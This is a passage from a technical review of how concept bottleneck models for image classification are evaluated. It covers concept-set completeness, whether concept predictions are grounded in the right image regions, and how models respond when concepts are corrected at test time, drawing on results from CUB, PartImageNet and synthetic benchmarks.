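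On the bird data, the choice of labels largely determines the highest task accuracy that the concepts allow. With class-level labels, each species has its own concept vector, so a lookup table can identify every bird. Kalampalikis and colleagues measured 100% task accuracy from the true class-level concepts. Saralajew and colleagues therefore used the crowdworkers' per-image labels.

Observed frequencies can't be used in the ceiling formula here, because there are $2^{112}$ possible vectors and fewer than 12,000 photographs. Most photographs probably have a unique vector, and the formula would treat each of those as perfectly identifiable. Saralajew and colleagues instead trained logistic regression, gradient-boosted decision trees and a small neural network on the true concept vectors of some photographs and tested them on others. The neural network did best, identifying the species correctly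 in 37.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% by chance. The other two were only slightly worse, which suggests that the labels limit accuracy more than the type of classifier does.

Published CBMs and CEMs often exceed 70% accuracy on CUB, usually after training on class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues trained theirs on the per-image labels, which makes for a closer comparison. Their CBM identified the species in 58% of images and their CEM in 68%, both still far above 37.5%.

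Saralajew and colleagues call the figure the centre of a "reference band" rather than a strict limit, for two reasons. The crowdworkers' labels contain mistakes, so cleaner labels for the same concepts might support a higher accuracy. An image model can also detect degrees that a yes-or-no label omits, such as how curved a beak is. Separately, the small training set can make a classifier's accuracy underestimate the ceiling, because about 24 photographs per species may not be enough for it to find the best rule.

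When Saralajew and colleagues hid all but the most certain annotations, the classifiers became less accurate because they lost more evidence than noise. Careful expert labels could support an accuracy well above 37.5%, but the actual figure is unknown.

### Forty part concepts for 158 classes

On PartImageNet, the hard CBMs got only 9% to 10% of the classes right despite their near-perfect concept accuracy. That was close to the best their concepts allow, because even an oracle that Alshami and colleagues trained, a classifier that receives the true part labels, got only about 12% right. The soft CBMs had a similar concept accuracy, 98% or 99%, but got 71% to 75% of the classes right, close to the black-box baseline's 77%.

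The ceiling is low because the 40 concepts are parts of only 11 broad kinds of object, such as "quadruped head" and "car body", so every animal in the quadruped group has the same four part concepts. If every photograph showed every part, there would be only 11 distinct concept vectors, and with equally common classes the ceiling would be 11/158, or about 7%. But some photographs hide parts. Annotators marked a quadruped head in 6,059 training images but a quadruped tail in only 2,202. The oracle does a little better than 7%, perhaps because the patterns of visible parts differ slightly between classes and some classes are more common than others.

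The high concept accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. Based on Alshami and colleagues' part counts, only about 7.6% of the concept labels in the training images are positive, so a model that marked every concept as absent would be about 92% accurate.

For each dataset, the last column of the table below shows how much of the black box's accuracy above chance the true concepts can support. It uses Yeh and colleagues' formula, applied to the true concepts with the black box as the model. The CelebA task is to predict whether a celebrity is smiling from seven other facial attributes, with chance taken as 50%. The Fashion-MNIST and CelebA accuracies come from Kalampalikis and colleagues. The CUB row combines Saralajew and colleagues' results with the 73% black-box accuracy that Alshami and colleagues report, so its last figure is approximate.

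| Dataset | Concepts | Classes | True concepts | Soft CBM | Black box | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartImageNet | 40 | 158 | 12% | 71% | 77% | 0.15 |
| CUB, per-image labels | 112 | 200 | 37.5% | 58% | 73% | 0.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8 | 10 | 60% | 91% | 93% | 0.60 |
| Fashion-MNIST with seasons | 11 | 10 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 1.09 |
| CelebA, smiling | 7 | 2 | 85% | 79% | 78% | 1.21 |

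In the last two rows, the true concepts allow a higher accuracy than the black box reached, so the CBM's errors must come from something other than the concept set, such as mispredicted concepts. A task accuracy below the reference doesn't show that the predicted concepts carry extra information, but it doesn't rule it out either.

In the first three rows, the CBM is more accurate than the true concepts appear to allow. On CUB, noisy labels and graded visual evidence might explain part of the difference. These explanations are much less plausible on PartImageNet, where the soft CBMs are about six times as accurate as the oracle and labels such as "quadruped head" do not distinguish one quadruped from another.

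These results show that the hard CBMs on PartImageNet get close to the highest task accuracy their concepts allow, even though that accuracy is low. The soft CBMs are more accurate, but a user who read their part predictions could not work out most of their answers. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that accuracy beyond what the concepts explain need not be a defect, because a useful model may need extra information when its concept set is incomplete. Even then, the part predictions do not explain the additional accuracy.

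### Scoring a concept set before training

If a dataset has concept labels, a researcher can run the oracle test before training any image model. Many recent CBMs are built without such labels. Instead, a language model writes the list of concepts, and a vision-language model, which maps images and text into a shared space, measures how well each concept matches an image.

A CBM's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its list of concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained CBMs in which both halves were linear on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The CBMs classified more than 85% of the photographs correctly even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters.

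Tapli and colleagues therefore propose an entropy-based score, part of a framework they call CBM-Suite, that needs no CBM training. For each image $i$, they measure its similarity to every concept, standardise the similarities and keep the 100 highest. The softmax function converts these values $a_{ij}$ into shares that sum to 1, and the entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{a_{il}}}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{j} q_{ij} \ln q_{ij}$$

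The score is the average of $H_i$ over all images, and lower is better. The entropy is low when a few concepts match an image much better than the rest, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln 100$, or about 4.61, when all 100 match equally well. A second, task-specific version averages the similarities over each class before computing the entropy.

Tapli and colleagues compared relevant concepts with terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law and with random strings. For the birds in CUB, the relevant concepts were the dataset's own attributes. For ImageNet100 and Places365, a set of scene photographs, they were lists written by the language model GPT-3. The entropies with SAIL, a vision-language model, were as follows.

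| Concept set | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 |

An entropy of 3.660 is equivalent to an even spread over about 39 concepts, and an entropy of 4.504 is equivalent to an even spread over about 90. The separation is clear on ImageNet100 and Places365 but much smaller on CUB.

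The result also depends heavily on the vision-language model. With CLIP, a widely used model, the Roman-law terms scored better on CUB than the birds' true attributes (4.422 against 4.456). Tapli and colleagues tested four vision-language models on the three datasets, and the Roman-law terms scored better than the relevant concepts in four of the twelve combinations, though usually by a small margin. They caution that no single threshold works for every model.

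They also tried using the score to clean up a concept set that was three quarters CUB attributes and one quarter random strings. Random strings made up 17.9% of the concepts removed using the score and 13.7% of those removed at random. Both figures are below the 25% that random removal should give on average, so this is weak evidence that the score can pick out bad concepts.

Even a reliable version of this score would measure whether the concepts are relevant to the task, not whether they are sufficient for it. "Quadruped head" and "quadruped tail" could match photographs of dogs far better than other concepts do, giving a low entropy, but they would match many other animals just as well. The task-specific version has the same limitation because it computes entropy within each class without comparing profiles between classes.

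*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead assesses a concept set after training, by replacing predicted concepts with their true values and measuring how much task accuracy improves. An incomplete or noisy set should limit the improvement. In tests that replaced some concepts with random ones, the improvement was more sensitive to the set's quality in a CBM trained with an information penalty than in a standard CBM.

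## Does an accurate concept prediction rest on the right evidence?

A concept prediction is grounded if it depends on the part of the input that shows the concept. An encoder that recognises a bird's species can predict "curved beak" correctly without detecting the beak, so concept accuracy can't show whether a prediction is grounded. To test this, researchers examine which pixels the prediction depends on, or change the image and measure how the prediction changes.

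Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, gave the first sign that a correct concept prediction can rest on the wrong evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) made these maps for the concepts of CBMs trained on CUB. In its examples, the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg with all three saliency methods tried, even though the models had predicted these concepts correctly. Independently trained CBMs had the same problem as jointly trained ones, so the label loss cannot be the only cause.

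In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues found that their models used the same pixels for several concepts. For a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow, the models also predicted concepts that were not visible in the image.

A few maps can't show how common the problem is, and Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to CBMs. Researchers later developed scores computed over whole datasets.

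### Scoring where the attribution falls

Huang, Song and colleagues introduced one such score in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). They locate the image region behind each concept prediction, check whether it matches the annotated body part, and average the result over images and concepts. According to Saralajew and colleagues, most concepts of standard CBMs failed this test with all eight encoders Huang and colleagues tried.

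The Energy Pointing Game (EPG) measures the match by degrees. An attribution method assigns each pixel a value $A_k(x)$ for its contribution to concept $k$, and a mask $M_k(x)$ is 1 on the annotated region and 0 elsewhere. EPG is the share of the positive attribution that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{EPG}_k(x) = \frac{\sum_{h,w} M_k(x)_{h,w}\,\max\big(A_k(x)_{h,w},\, 0\big)}{\sum_{h,w} \max\big(A_k(x)_{h,w},\, 0\big)}$$

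Alshami and colleagues computed this score for six CBMs on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, a set of photographs with 89 part concepts. With Grad-CAM, an attribution method that produces coarse heat maps, they report scores of around 40% for hard CBMs on CUB, 16% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part. The table below shows the range of the six models' averages for each attribution method.

| Dataset | Evenly spread attribution | Input×Gradient | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
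|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | not known | 22–29% | 26–40% | 53–68% |
| PartImageNet | about 7% | 11–12% | 11–17% | 20–23% |
| Pascal-Part | about 5% | 5–6% | 6–7% | 8–10% |

The second column gives a baseline, the EPG that would result if attribution were spread evenly over the image. It equals the share of the image that the mask covers. The two figures are approximate because they are averages of the mask sizes that Alshami and colleagues list for their training images. On Pascal-Part, the Grad-CAM scores are barely above this baseline. On PartImageNet, they are up to about twice as high, so the maps place more attribution on the right part than an even spread would, but most of it still falls elsewhere.

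The higher scores on CUB may not mean better grounding. Alshami and colleagues list whole-bird mask sizes for CUB. If they used these masks for the EPG, the CUB scores measure only how much attribution falls on the bird, so a model that used the head to predict wing colour could still score well.

EPG also depends heavily on the attribution method. The same standard CBM on CUB scored 0.22 with Input×Gradient, 0.28 with Grad-CAM and 0.65 with Guided Grad-CAM. The method can also change how models rank. Across the six models, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient scores was −0.03 on CUB and −0.37 on Pascal-Part. EPG scores from a single attribution method are therefore weak evidence that one model is better grounded than another.

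Alshami and colleagues also propose a score called semantic coherence, which measures whether a concept's attribution falls on similar-looking things in different images. They take visual features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and average them over each image, weighted by the positive attribution for concept $k$. Scaled to length 1, the result is a vector $u_k(x)$ that describes the highlighted region. The score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ images that contain the concept:

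$$S_k = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} u_k(x_i)^\top u_k(x_j)$$

The six models averaged 46% to 52% on CUB, 42% to 45% on PartImageNet and 34% to 40% on Pascal-Part. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the maps are fairly consistent but too broad, often covering the whole object. The score needs no part masks, but it can't show that a model uses the right region, because a model that always used the head to predict "red wing" could be highly coherent.

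### Covering or blurring the part

Some tests change the image instead of using attribution methods. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define a concept's local region as a smallest set of input features that fully determines the concept. For "tail colour", this would be pixels on the tail. They black out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept, and measure how much the predicted probability changes. If the prediction rests on the right evidence, the probability should change a lot when the concept's own region is blacked out and very little when the unrelated region is.

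| Data and model | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes, CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO (everyday scenes), CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB, CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |

On the synthetic images, which contain triangles and squares whose shapes are independent of one another, the test gave the pattern expected of a grounded model. On CUB, it made almost no difference which part was covered. In one example, the model predicted the same tail colour after the tail was blacked out, and Raman and colleagues conclude that it infers the colour from the body or head.

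They also ran a stricter test, which searches for the change outside the local region that moves the prediction most. On the synthetic images, they could move the predictions of a seven-layer CBM across the full range from 0 to 1, even though its concept accuracy was perfect and covering unrelated shapes had little effect. The test shows that pixels outside the region can control a prediction, but the changes it finds may never occur in real images.

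Saralajew and colleagues blurred body parts on CUB instead of blacking them out, and compared a CEM with their constrained small-patch model. The table shows the average drop in score for concepts that are present. The last two rows are calculated from the differences they report.

| Blurred area | CEM (scores from 0 to 1) | Constrained model (scores from −1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Part that shows the concept | 0.034 | 0.437 |
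| Unrelated part | 0.031 | 0.284 |
| Random area | 0.017 | 0.082 |

The two models use different scales, so values can't be compared across columns. For the CEM, blurring the right part had almost the same effect as blurring an unrelated one, which agrees with Raman and colleagues' result. For the constrained model, blurring the right part had about one and a half times the effect of blurring an unrelated one. Blurring the right part also changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, so a user would often see a different prediction with almost the same concept scores.

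A small fall in a probability doesn't always mean the evidence was unimportant. If a CEM's logit for "red wing" fell from 6 to 4, the probability would fall only from 0.998 to 0.982. Comparing logits would reduce this problem. Blurred and blacked-out parts also look unnatural, so some of the change in the prediction may come from the damage itself. The unrelated and random areas are needed as controls for this effect.

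### Swapping one attribute

Instead of covering a wing, which removes evidence, a test can change its colour to one that contradicts the species. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, built a test from images with such contradictions, for example a blue jay with a yellow crown. An ordinary image generator tends to draw a normal blue jay when asked for this bird, so they generate two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. Early on, they average the two images wherever these are similar, which carries the crown over to the jay. Later they let the images diverge, and they discard the second one.

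The dataset has 38,400 images, covering 768 combinations of species and attribute. Bader and colleagues used a vision-language model to filter out failed edits, and human checkers then removed unreliable attributes and combinations. They report two scores over the $N$ images:

$$S^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{c}_{\text{new}}(x) = 1\big), \qquad S^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{c}_{\text{old}}(x) = 0\big)$$

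$S^+$ is how often the model detects the new attribute, such as the yellow crown, and $S^-$ is how often it correctly leaves out the old one, the blue crown. All ten CBM variants that Bader and colleagues tested had an $S^+$ below 50%, which is chance level, while people scored 94%. The six CBMs that Alshami and colleagues tested scored 28% to 34%.

A low $S^+$ alone is ambiguous, because a model that always predicts "absent" would have an $S^+$ of 0 and a perfect $S^-$. A more informative comparison is between how often a model predicts the new attribute ($S^+$) and how often it predicts the old one ($1 - S^-$).

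| Model | New attribute predicted | Old attribute predicted | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Joint CBM | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| CBM trained separately for each concept | 0.4% | 0.0% | 79.4% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

The independent and joint CBMs predicted the missing attribute, such as a blue crown, more often than the visible one, such as a yellow crown, as would be expected if they recognise the species and predict its usual concepts. All six of Alshami and colleagues' models did the same. The CBM trained separately for each concept almost never predicted either attribute, so its low $S^+$ reflects a tendency to predict "absent".

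Bader and colleagues' CEM looks much better, but its concept accuracy on CUB was only about that of the baseline that predicts every concept absent. Alshami and colleagues' CEM, which had a concept accuracy of 96%, predicted the new attribute in 33% of images and the old one in 48%. The apparent advantage may therefore come from how Bader and colleagues trained their model rather than from the CEM design.

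Since the images are synthetic, models might also fail because generated birds look different from photographed ones. Bader and colleagues reduced this risk by using only 33 species whose generated images a separate classifier always recognised. Their checkers judged 98.9% of the attribute labels correct. But the test covers only unusual combinations, so a model that fails it may still predict concepts accurately for ordinary birds.

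### Limiting the encoder to small patches

Saralajew and colleagues also restricted what the encoder could use. An ordinary deep network combines information from most or all of the image. A BagNet computes each of its features from one small square, so evidence from the head cannot affect the features of a patch that contains only the tail. For each concept $i$, they compare the features at every position $(u,v)$ with a learned concept vector $p_i$ and keep the best match:

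$$\text{score}_i(x) = \max_{(u,v)} \frac{z_i(u,v) \cdot p_i}{\lVert z_i(u,v)\rVert \, \lVert p_i\rVert}$$

Here $z_i(u,v)$ is the feature vector for concept $i$ at position $(u,v)$. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors makes the score depend only on their directions. The encoders were trained only on class-level concept labels, then evaluated by how accurately a linear probe could identify the species from the concept scores.

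| Encoder | Patch size in pixels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 16% |

Moving from the full image to 33-pixel patches lowered concept accuracy by 5 points but species accuracy by 29 points. Much of the species information in the ResNet50's concept scores therefore seems to come from combining evidence across the image. Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the network may alter more than the patch size. Very small patches also remove legitimate evidence, since a 9-pixel square is too small to show the shape of a wing. At that size, concept accuracy was below the roughly 80% that a baseline gets by predicting every concept absent.

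Using small patches does not guarantee that a concept score rests on the right evidence either. Each score comes from a single patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether that patch lay near the right body part. The table shows how often the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the annotated point, in images 224 pixels wide.

| Concept's body part | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
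|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model mostly used the head to predict body, wing and tail concepts. Because the head is highly distinctive and every photograph of a species has the same labels, the head predicts tail colour even when the tail is hidden. Blurring tests confirmed this reliance, with scores falling by 0.755 on average when the head was blurred and by 0.135 for other parts. Per-image labels reduced this reliance on the head, but the model still rarely located tails and legs. The check covers only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present and whose body part was visible, so it excludes false positives.

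### Training data that separates the concepts

The effect of the labels suggests that poor grounding is not inherent to CBMs, and Furby and colleagues found direct evidence of this with their pictures of three playing cards. When the cards appeared in many combinations and every label was accurate, 70% to 80% of the positive attribution for most concepts fell on the right card. The share was 30% to 40% for a network trained without concept labels, and an even spread would put a third on each card.

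They then used class-level labels, with a fixed set of three cards for each type of poker hand. The two and four of hearts, for example, now always appeared together, so the model could not learn which card belonged to which concept. For most concepts, the model's attributions no longer matched the right card. It still correctly located the four of clubs, which appeared in different combinations.

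Results on real images were less clear. On chest x-rays with per-image labels, the maps differed between concepts and often overlapped the areas that radiologists had marked, but even the concept with the best overlap had just under 40% of its positive attribution inside those areas. With class-level labels, the maps highlighted similar areas for all concepts. Raman and colleagues also found that training on more varied combinations of concepts made each concept's prediction depend less on the other concepts in the image, for both synthetic shapes and photographs.

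### When correlated evidence is acceptable

A birdwatcher who sees only the front half of a crow can still say that its tail is black, and will almost always be right. There is a reasonable case for letting a model make the same inference. Raman and colleagues reply that such predictions may be accurate but blur the separation between concepts and labels, which makes them untrustworthy as explanations. How much this matters depends on what the predictions are for.

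Which pixels the model used matters little to someone searching a photo archive for species with black tails, provided the new photographs resemble the training data. Some concepts, such as a bird's size or overall shape, have no single local region, so the model is right to use the whole bird. Furby and colleagues also accept correlations between concepts when the designer intends them.

Grounding matters when the usual correlations may fail, as with a young bird whose plumage differs from the adult's, and when a user wants to correct a concept. Saralajew and colleagues argue that if the score for "curved beak" actually tracks the species, the label predictor learns to treat it as evidence of the species. A user who inspects the beak and changes the score then supplies a value with a different meaning from the one the label predictor learned.

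The risk is greatest when the concepts serve as reasons for the answer. Suppose an encoder has learned to predict bone spurs from a narrowed joint space, because the two often occur together. For a patient with a narrowed joint space and no spurs, it may predict both. A radiologist who treats them as separate findings would count the same evidence twice and might grade the knee too severely.

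## What does correcting concepts at test time reveal?

A radiologist who notices that a CBM has missed a bone spur can enter the correct value and have the model recompute the grade. Researchers call this an intervention. They simulate it on test data to see how correcting the concepts changes the final answer, which neither concept accuracy nor task accuracy measures.

The researcher picks a set $S$ of concepts, replaces their predicted values with the true ones, leaves the others alone and runs the label predictor again:

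$$\hat{c}^{\,S}_j = \begin{cases} c_j & \text{if } j \in S \\ \hat{c}_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\,S} = f(\hat{c}^{\,S})$$

Suppose a label predictor adds the severity of bone spurs to the severity of joint-space narrowing. If the encoder predicts 0 and 1 for a knee whose true values are 1 and 1, correcting the spur value changes the predicted grade from 1 to 2. To draw an intervention curve, a researcher measures task accuracy over the whole test set with no corrections, then one, then two, and plots it against the number of corrections.

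An intervention changes a number inside the model, so its effect on the prediction doesn't show what causes disease in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the predicted swelling can still improve the predicted arthritis grade.

### Which concept to correct first

The order of corrections matters because each one takes an expert's time, and some concepts affect the answer much more than others. For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected each concept alone on validation data, ranked the concepts by how much the grade prediction improved, and used that order for every test x-ray. For the birds, they corrected concepts in random order because they had retrained the models on the validation data and had none left for ranking.

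*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* compares several other criteria for choosing which concept to correct. One selects the concept with the most uncertain prediction, and another selects the concept that contributes most to the predicted label. A third, which takes more computation, selects the concept whose correction is expected to change the label prediction most. The paper also tests selecting the concept with the largest error, but this works only in simulation because it requires the true concept values.

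Skirzyński and colleagues use a score they call responsiveness. For a set $S$ of yes-or-no concepts, it is the probability that correcting them would change the predicted label, if the encoder's own probabilities are right:

$$\text{resp}(S) = \sum_{a \in \{0,1\}^{|S|}} p(a)\,\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}^{\,a} \neq \hat{y}\big]$$

Here $a$ runs over the possible values of the concepts in $S$, $p(a)$ is the probability the encoder assigns to $a$, and $\hat{y}^{\,a}$ is the label predicted with those values. If the encoder gives a 60% chance that a wing is red, and the predicted species would change only if the wing were not red, the responsiveness is 0.4. They correct an input only when the score exceeds 0.2.

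### Complications on the bird data

Many of the 112 bird concepts describe the same property as other concepts. "Red wing" and "black wing" both describe wing colour, so a person who looks at the wing can judge both at once. Koh and colleagues therefore correct all the concepts for a property together.

In their sequential and joint bird models, the label predictor receives logits, and no logit corresponds exactly to a true value of 0 or 1. To correct a concept, they replace its logit with the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training images if the concept is present, and with the 5th percentile if it is absent. This could work badly for rare concepts. They kept concepts that as few as ten of the 200 species have, and a concept that rare is present in about 5% of photographs. Even if the encoder ranked every photograph correctly, the 95th percentile would lie near the boundary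 between photographs with the concept and those without it, so correcting the concept to "present" might supply an ambiguous score.

The class-level labels also give values for parts that a photograph doesn't show. Koh and colleagues set the concepts of hidden parts to "absent", whatever the species' label, to avoid corrections that no person could make. They still describe the results as optimistic, because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and all birds of a species share the same values. Each species also has its own set of values, so correcting many groups comes close to telling the model the species, and high accuracy at the end of a CUB curve is partly due to the labels.

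### Similar accuracies, different responses

On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the RMSE of the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The benefit depended on the training method. The independently trained model was slightly worse than the sequential and joint ones with no corrections, but it was the best with all ten concepts corrected. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which is what corrections supply, while the other two had learned from predicted ones. The joint model with the overly low $\lambda$ of 0.01 got slightly worse when concepts were corrected.

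Koh and colleagues also replaced the three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer. This left the encoder unchanged in the independent and sequential models, so their concept accuracy was identical, and their task accuracy before correction was similar. But the linear versions gained less from corrections, which the researchers could not explain. Perhaps the grade depends on combinations of signs that a weighted sum captures poorly, and errors in the predicted concepts hide this weakness until they are corrected.

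Results on the bird dataset were similar. The independently trained model again benefited most from correction, although large gains took several groups of corrections, probably because many corrections made in a random order fall on irrelevant concepts. The joint model that passed probabilities made more errors before correction than the one that passed logits, but correction helped it more.

Koh and colleagues conclude that task accuracy and concept accuracy do not fully determine how well a model responds to correction. The response also depends on how the label predictor handles the change from predicted to true concept values, and on which functions it can represent. Average concept accuracy may also hide differences between concepts that matter for correction.

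### Summarising an intervention curve

To compare models, researchers often reduce the curve to one number. Let $A(i)$ be the task accuracy after correcting $i$ of $n$ groups. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses the area under the intervention curve and a normalised version:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{TTI}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A(i), \qquad \text{NAUC}_{\text{TTI}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(A(i) - A(i-1)\big) = \frac{A(n) - A(0)}{n}$$

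TTI stands for test-time intervention. The area under the TTI curve is the average accuracy after correction, and the normalised version is the average gain per group. When these gains are summed, the intermediate terms cancel, so only the accuracies at the two ends of the curve affect the result.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose an intervention score that uses only the last point:

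$$S_{\text{int}} = A_{\text{ref}} - A(n)$$

The reference $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy of the same kind of label predictor when trained separately on the true concepts. Subtracting from $A_{\text{ref}}$ avoids penalising a model for a task its label predictor could never have fitted. A lower score is better, and the order in which concepts are corrected does not affect it.

Consider two invented models with four concept groups and a reference accuracy of 96%.

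| Groups corrected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area | Gain per group | $S_{\text{int}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 76% | 82% | 88% | 94% | 85% | 6 points | 0.02 |
| Model B | 80% | 72% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 76% | 1 point | 0.12 |

Model B is the more accurate of the two until someone corrects it. Its gain per group is positive even though the first two corrections lower its accuracy by 10 points, so a user who stopped there would have been better off making no corrections. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports pronounced dips of this kind for soft, jointly trained CBMs. The area under the curve has a different weakness, because a model that starts out accurate can score well even if corrections add nothing. Publishing the whole curve is safer.

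Parisini and colleagues found pairs of models that barely differ in concept accuracy or task accuracy. The table shows three pairs, trained on a synthetic dataset of numbers (TabularToy) and two datasets of synthetic shape images.

| Data | Values passed, weight on concept loss | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | $S_{\text{int}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probabilities, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
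| TabularToy | logits, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | logits, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | logits, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.674 |

Both 3dshapes models look perfect. But replacing all the predicted concepts of the second with true values leaves it 67 points below the reference.

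### What a falling curve shows

Parisini and colleagues argue that if true concept values make a model less accurate, its label predictor must have been relying on something in the predicted values that the true ones lack. They therefore treat a poor curve as proof of leakage. A good curve does not rule out leakage, because task accuracy may be too coarse to detect small amounts. The curve can even be misleading for CEMs, because these models receive corrections during training and ones with more leakage may respond better to corrections.

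If correcting concepts lowers task accuracy, the label predictor is fitted to something other than the true values. Leakage is one possible reason, but the drop doesn't prove it. Suppose an encoder always predicts half the true severity of a bone spur, and the label predictor has learned to double it. Supplying the true severity then doubles the spur's contribution to the grade and makes the answer worse, even though the halved values contained no extra information. Sequential training encourages this kind of compensation. Substituting percentiles for logits can also give the label predictor combinations of scores that were absent from its training data.

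Correcting concepts can lower accuracy on real photographs too. *SL-CBM* (2026) reports this on CUB for two other concept-based models, PCBM and CSS, and attributes the drop to concepts that the models had not learned faithfully.

An overall improvement can also hide new errors. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), raising the score of every concept marked as present lifted CUB accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits fixed 61% of the original errors but made 10% of the originally correct predictions wrong. Given the published net gain of 388 photographs, that is about 830 newly correct predictions and 440 newly wrong ones.

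### Tracing failures with a synthetic benchmark

On real data it is hard to tell why a correction failed, because the labels may be wrong or an important concept missing. Skirzyński and colleagues built a dataset in which they can tell, using cartoon robots of two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. A robot's type depends on a weighted combination of its body parts. Pointy feet count most towards Glorp, and knees count against it. The images are so small (32 by 32 pixels) that the encoder can only guess whether a robot has knees. A black-box baseline identifies 88% of the robots.

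The models were trained on different lists of concepts. The "oracle" list has seven concepts from the true rule. The "discovered" list simulates what annotators would write if they saw only a sample of robots. It replaces "pointy feet" with the six specific foot types in the training data, while the test data has ten. A third list came from a language model, and an automated method then scored the concepts. The table shows the accuracy of a CBM trained on each list with three correctors: a perfect one, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model that is given a larger version of the image.

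| Concept list | Corrector | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Perfect | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Oracle | Expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Oracle | Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Discovered | Perfect | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Discovered | Expert | 77.6% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| Discovered | Language model | 77.6% | 80.5% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
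| Written by a language model | Perfect | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Written by a language model | Expert | 72.7% | 61.9% | 58.2% | 55.4% |
| Written by a language model | Language model | 72.7% | 52.8% | 44.6% | 41.1% |

With the oracle list, the expert helped most when making a single correction. Further corrections probably overwrote predictions that were already right. The language model was also right about 80% of the time on the oracle and discovered concepts, but it was no better than chance on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two correctors' answers on knees alone, the results reversed. With one correction on the oracle list, the language model reached 88.5% and the expert 84.0%. Average accuracy can therefore be as misleading for a corrector as it is for a model's concept predictions.

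Knees also show that a change that raises task accuracy can reduce the benefit of correcting concepts. Forcing the label predictor to ignore knees made the CBM more accurate before any intervention, because it no longer relied on a guess. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model.

With the discovered list, even perfect corrections left the CBM about 2 points below the black box. The cause is the four unfamiliar foot types, which 40% of the test robots have. All six foot concepts are correctly "absent" for these robots, so no correction can indicate whether their feet are pointy. After all corrections, the model classified 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest correctly. With the oracle list, the figures were 91% and 93%.

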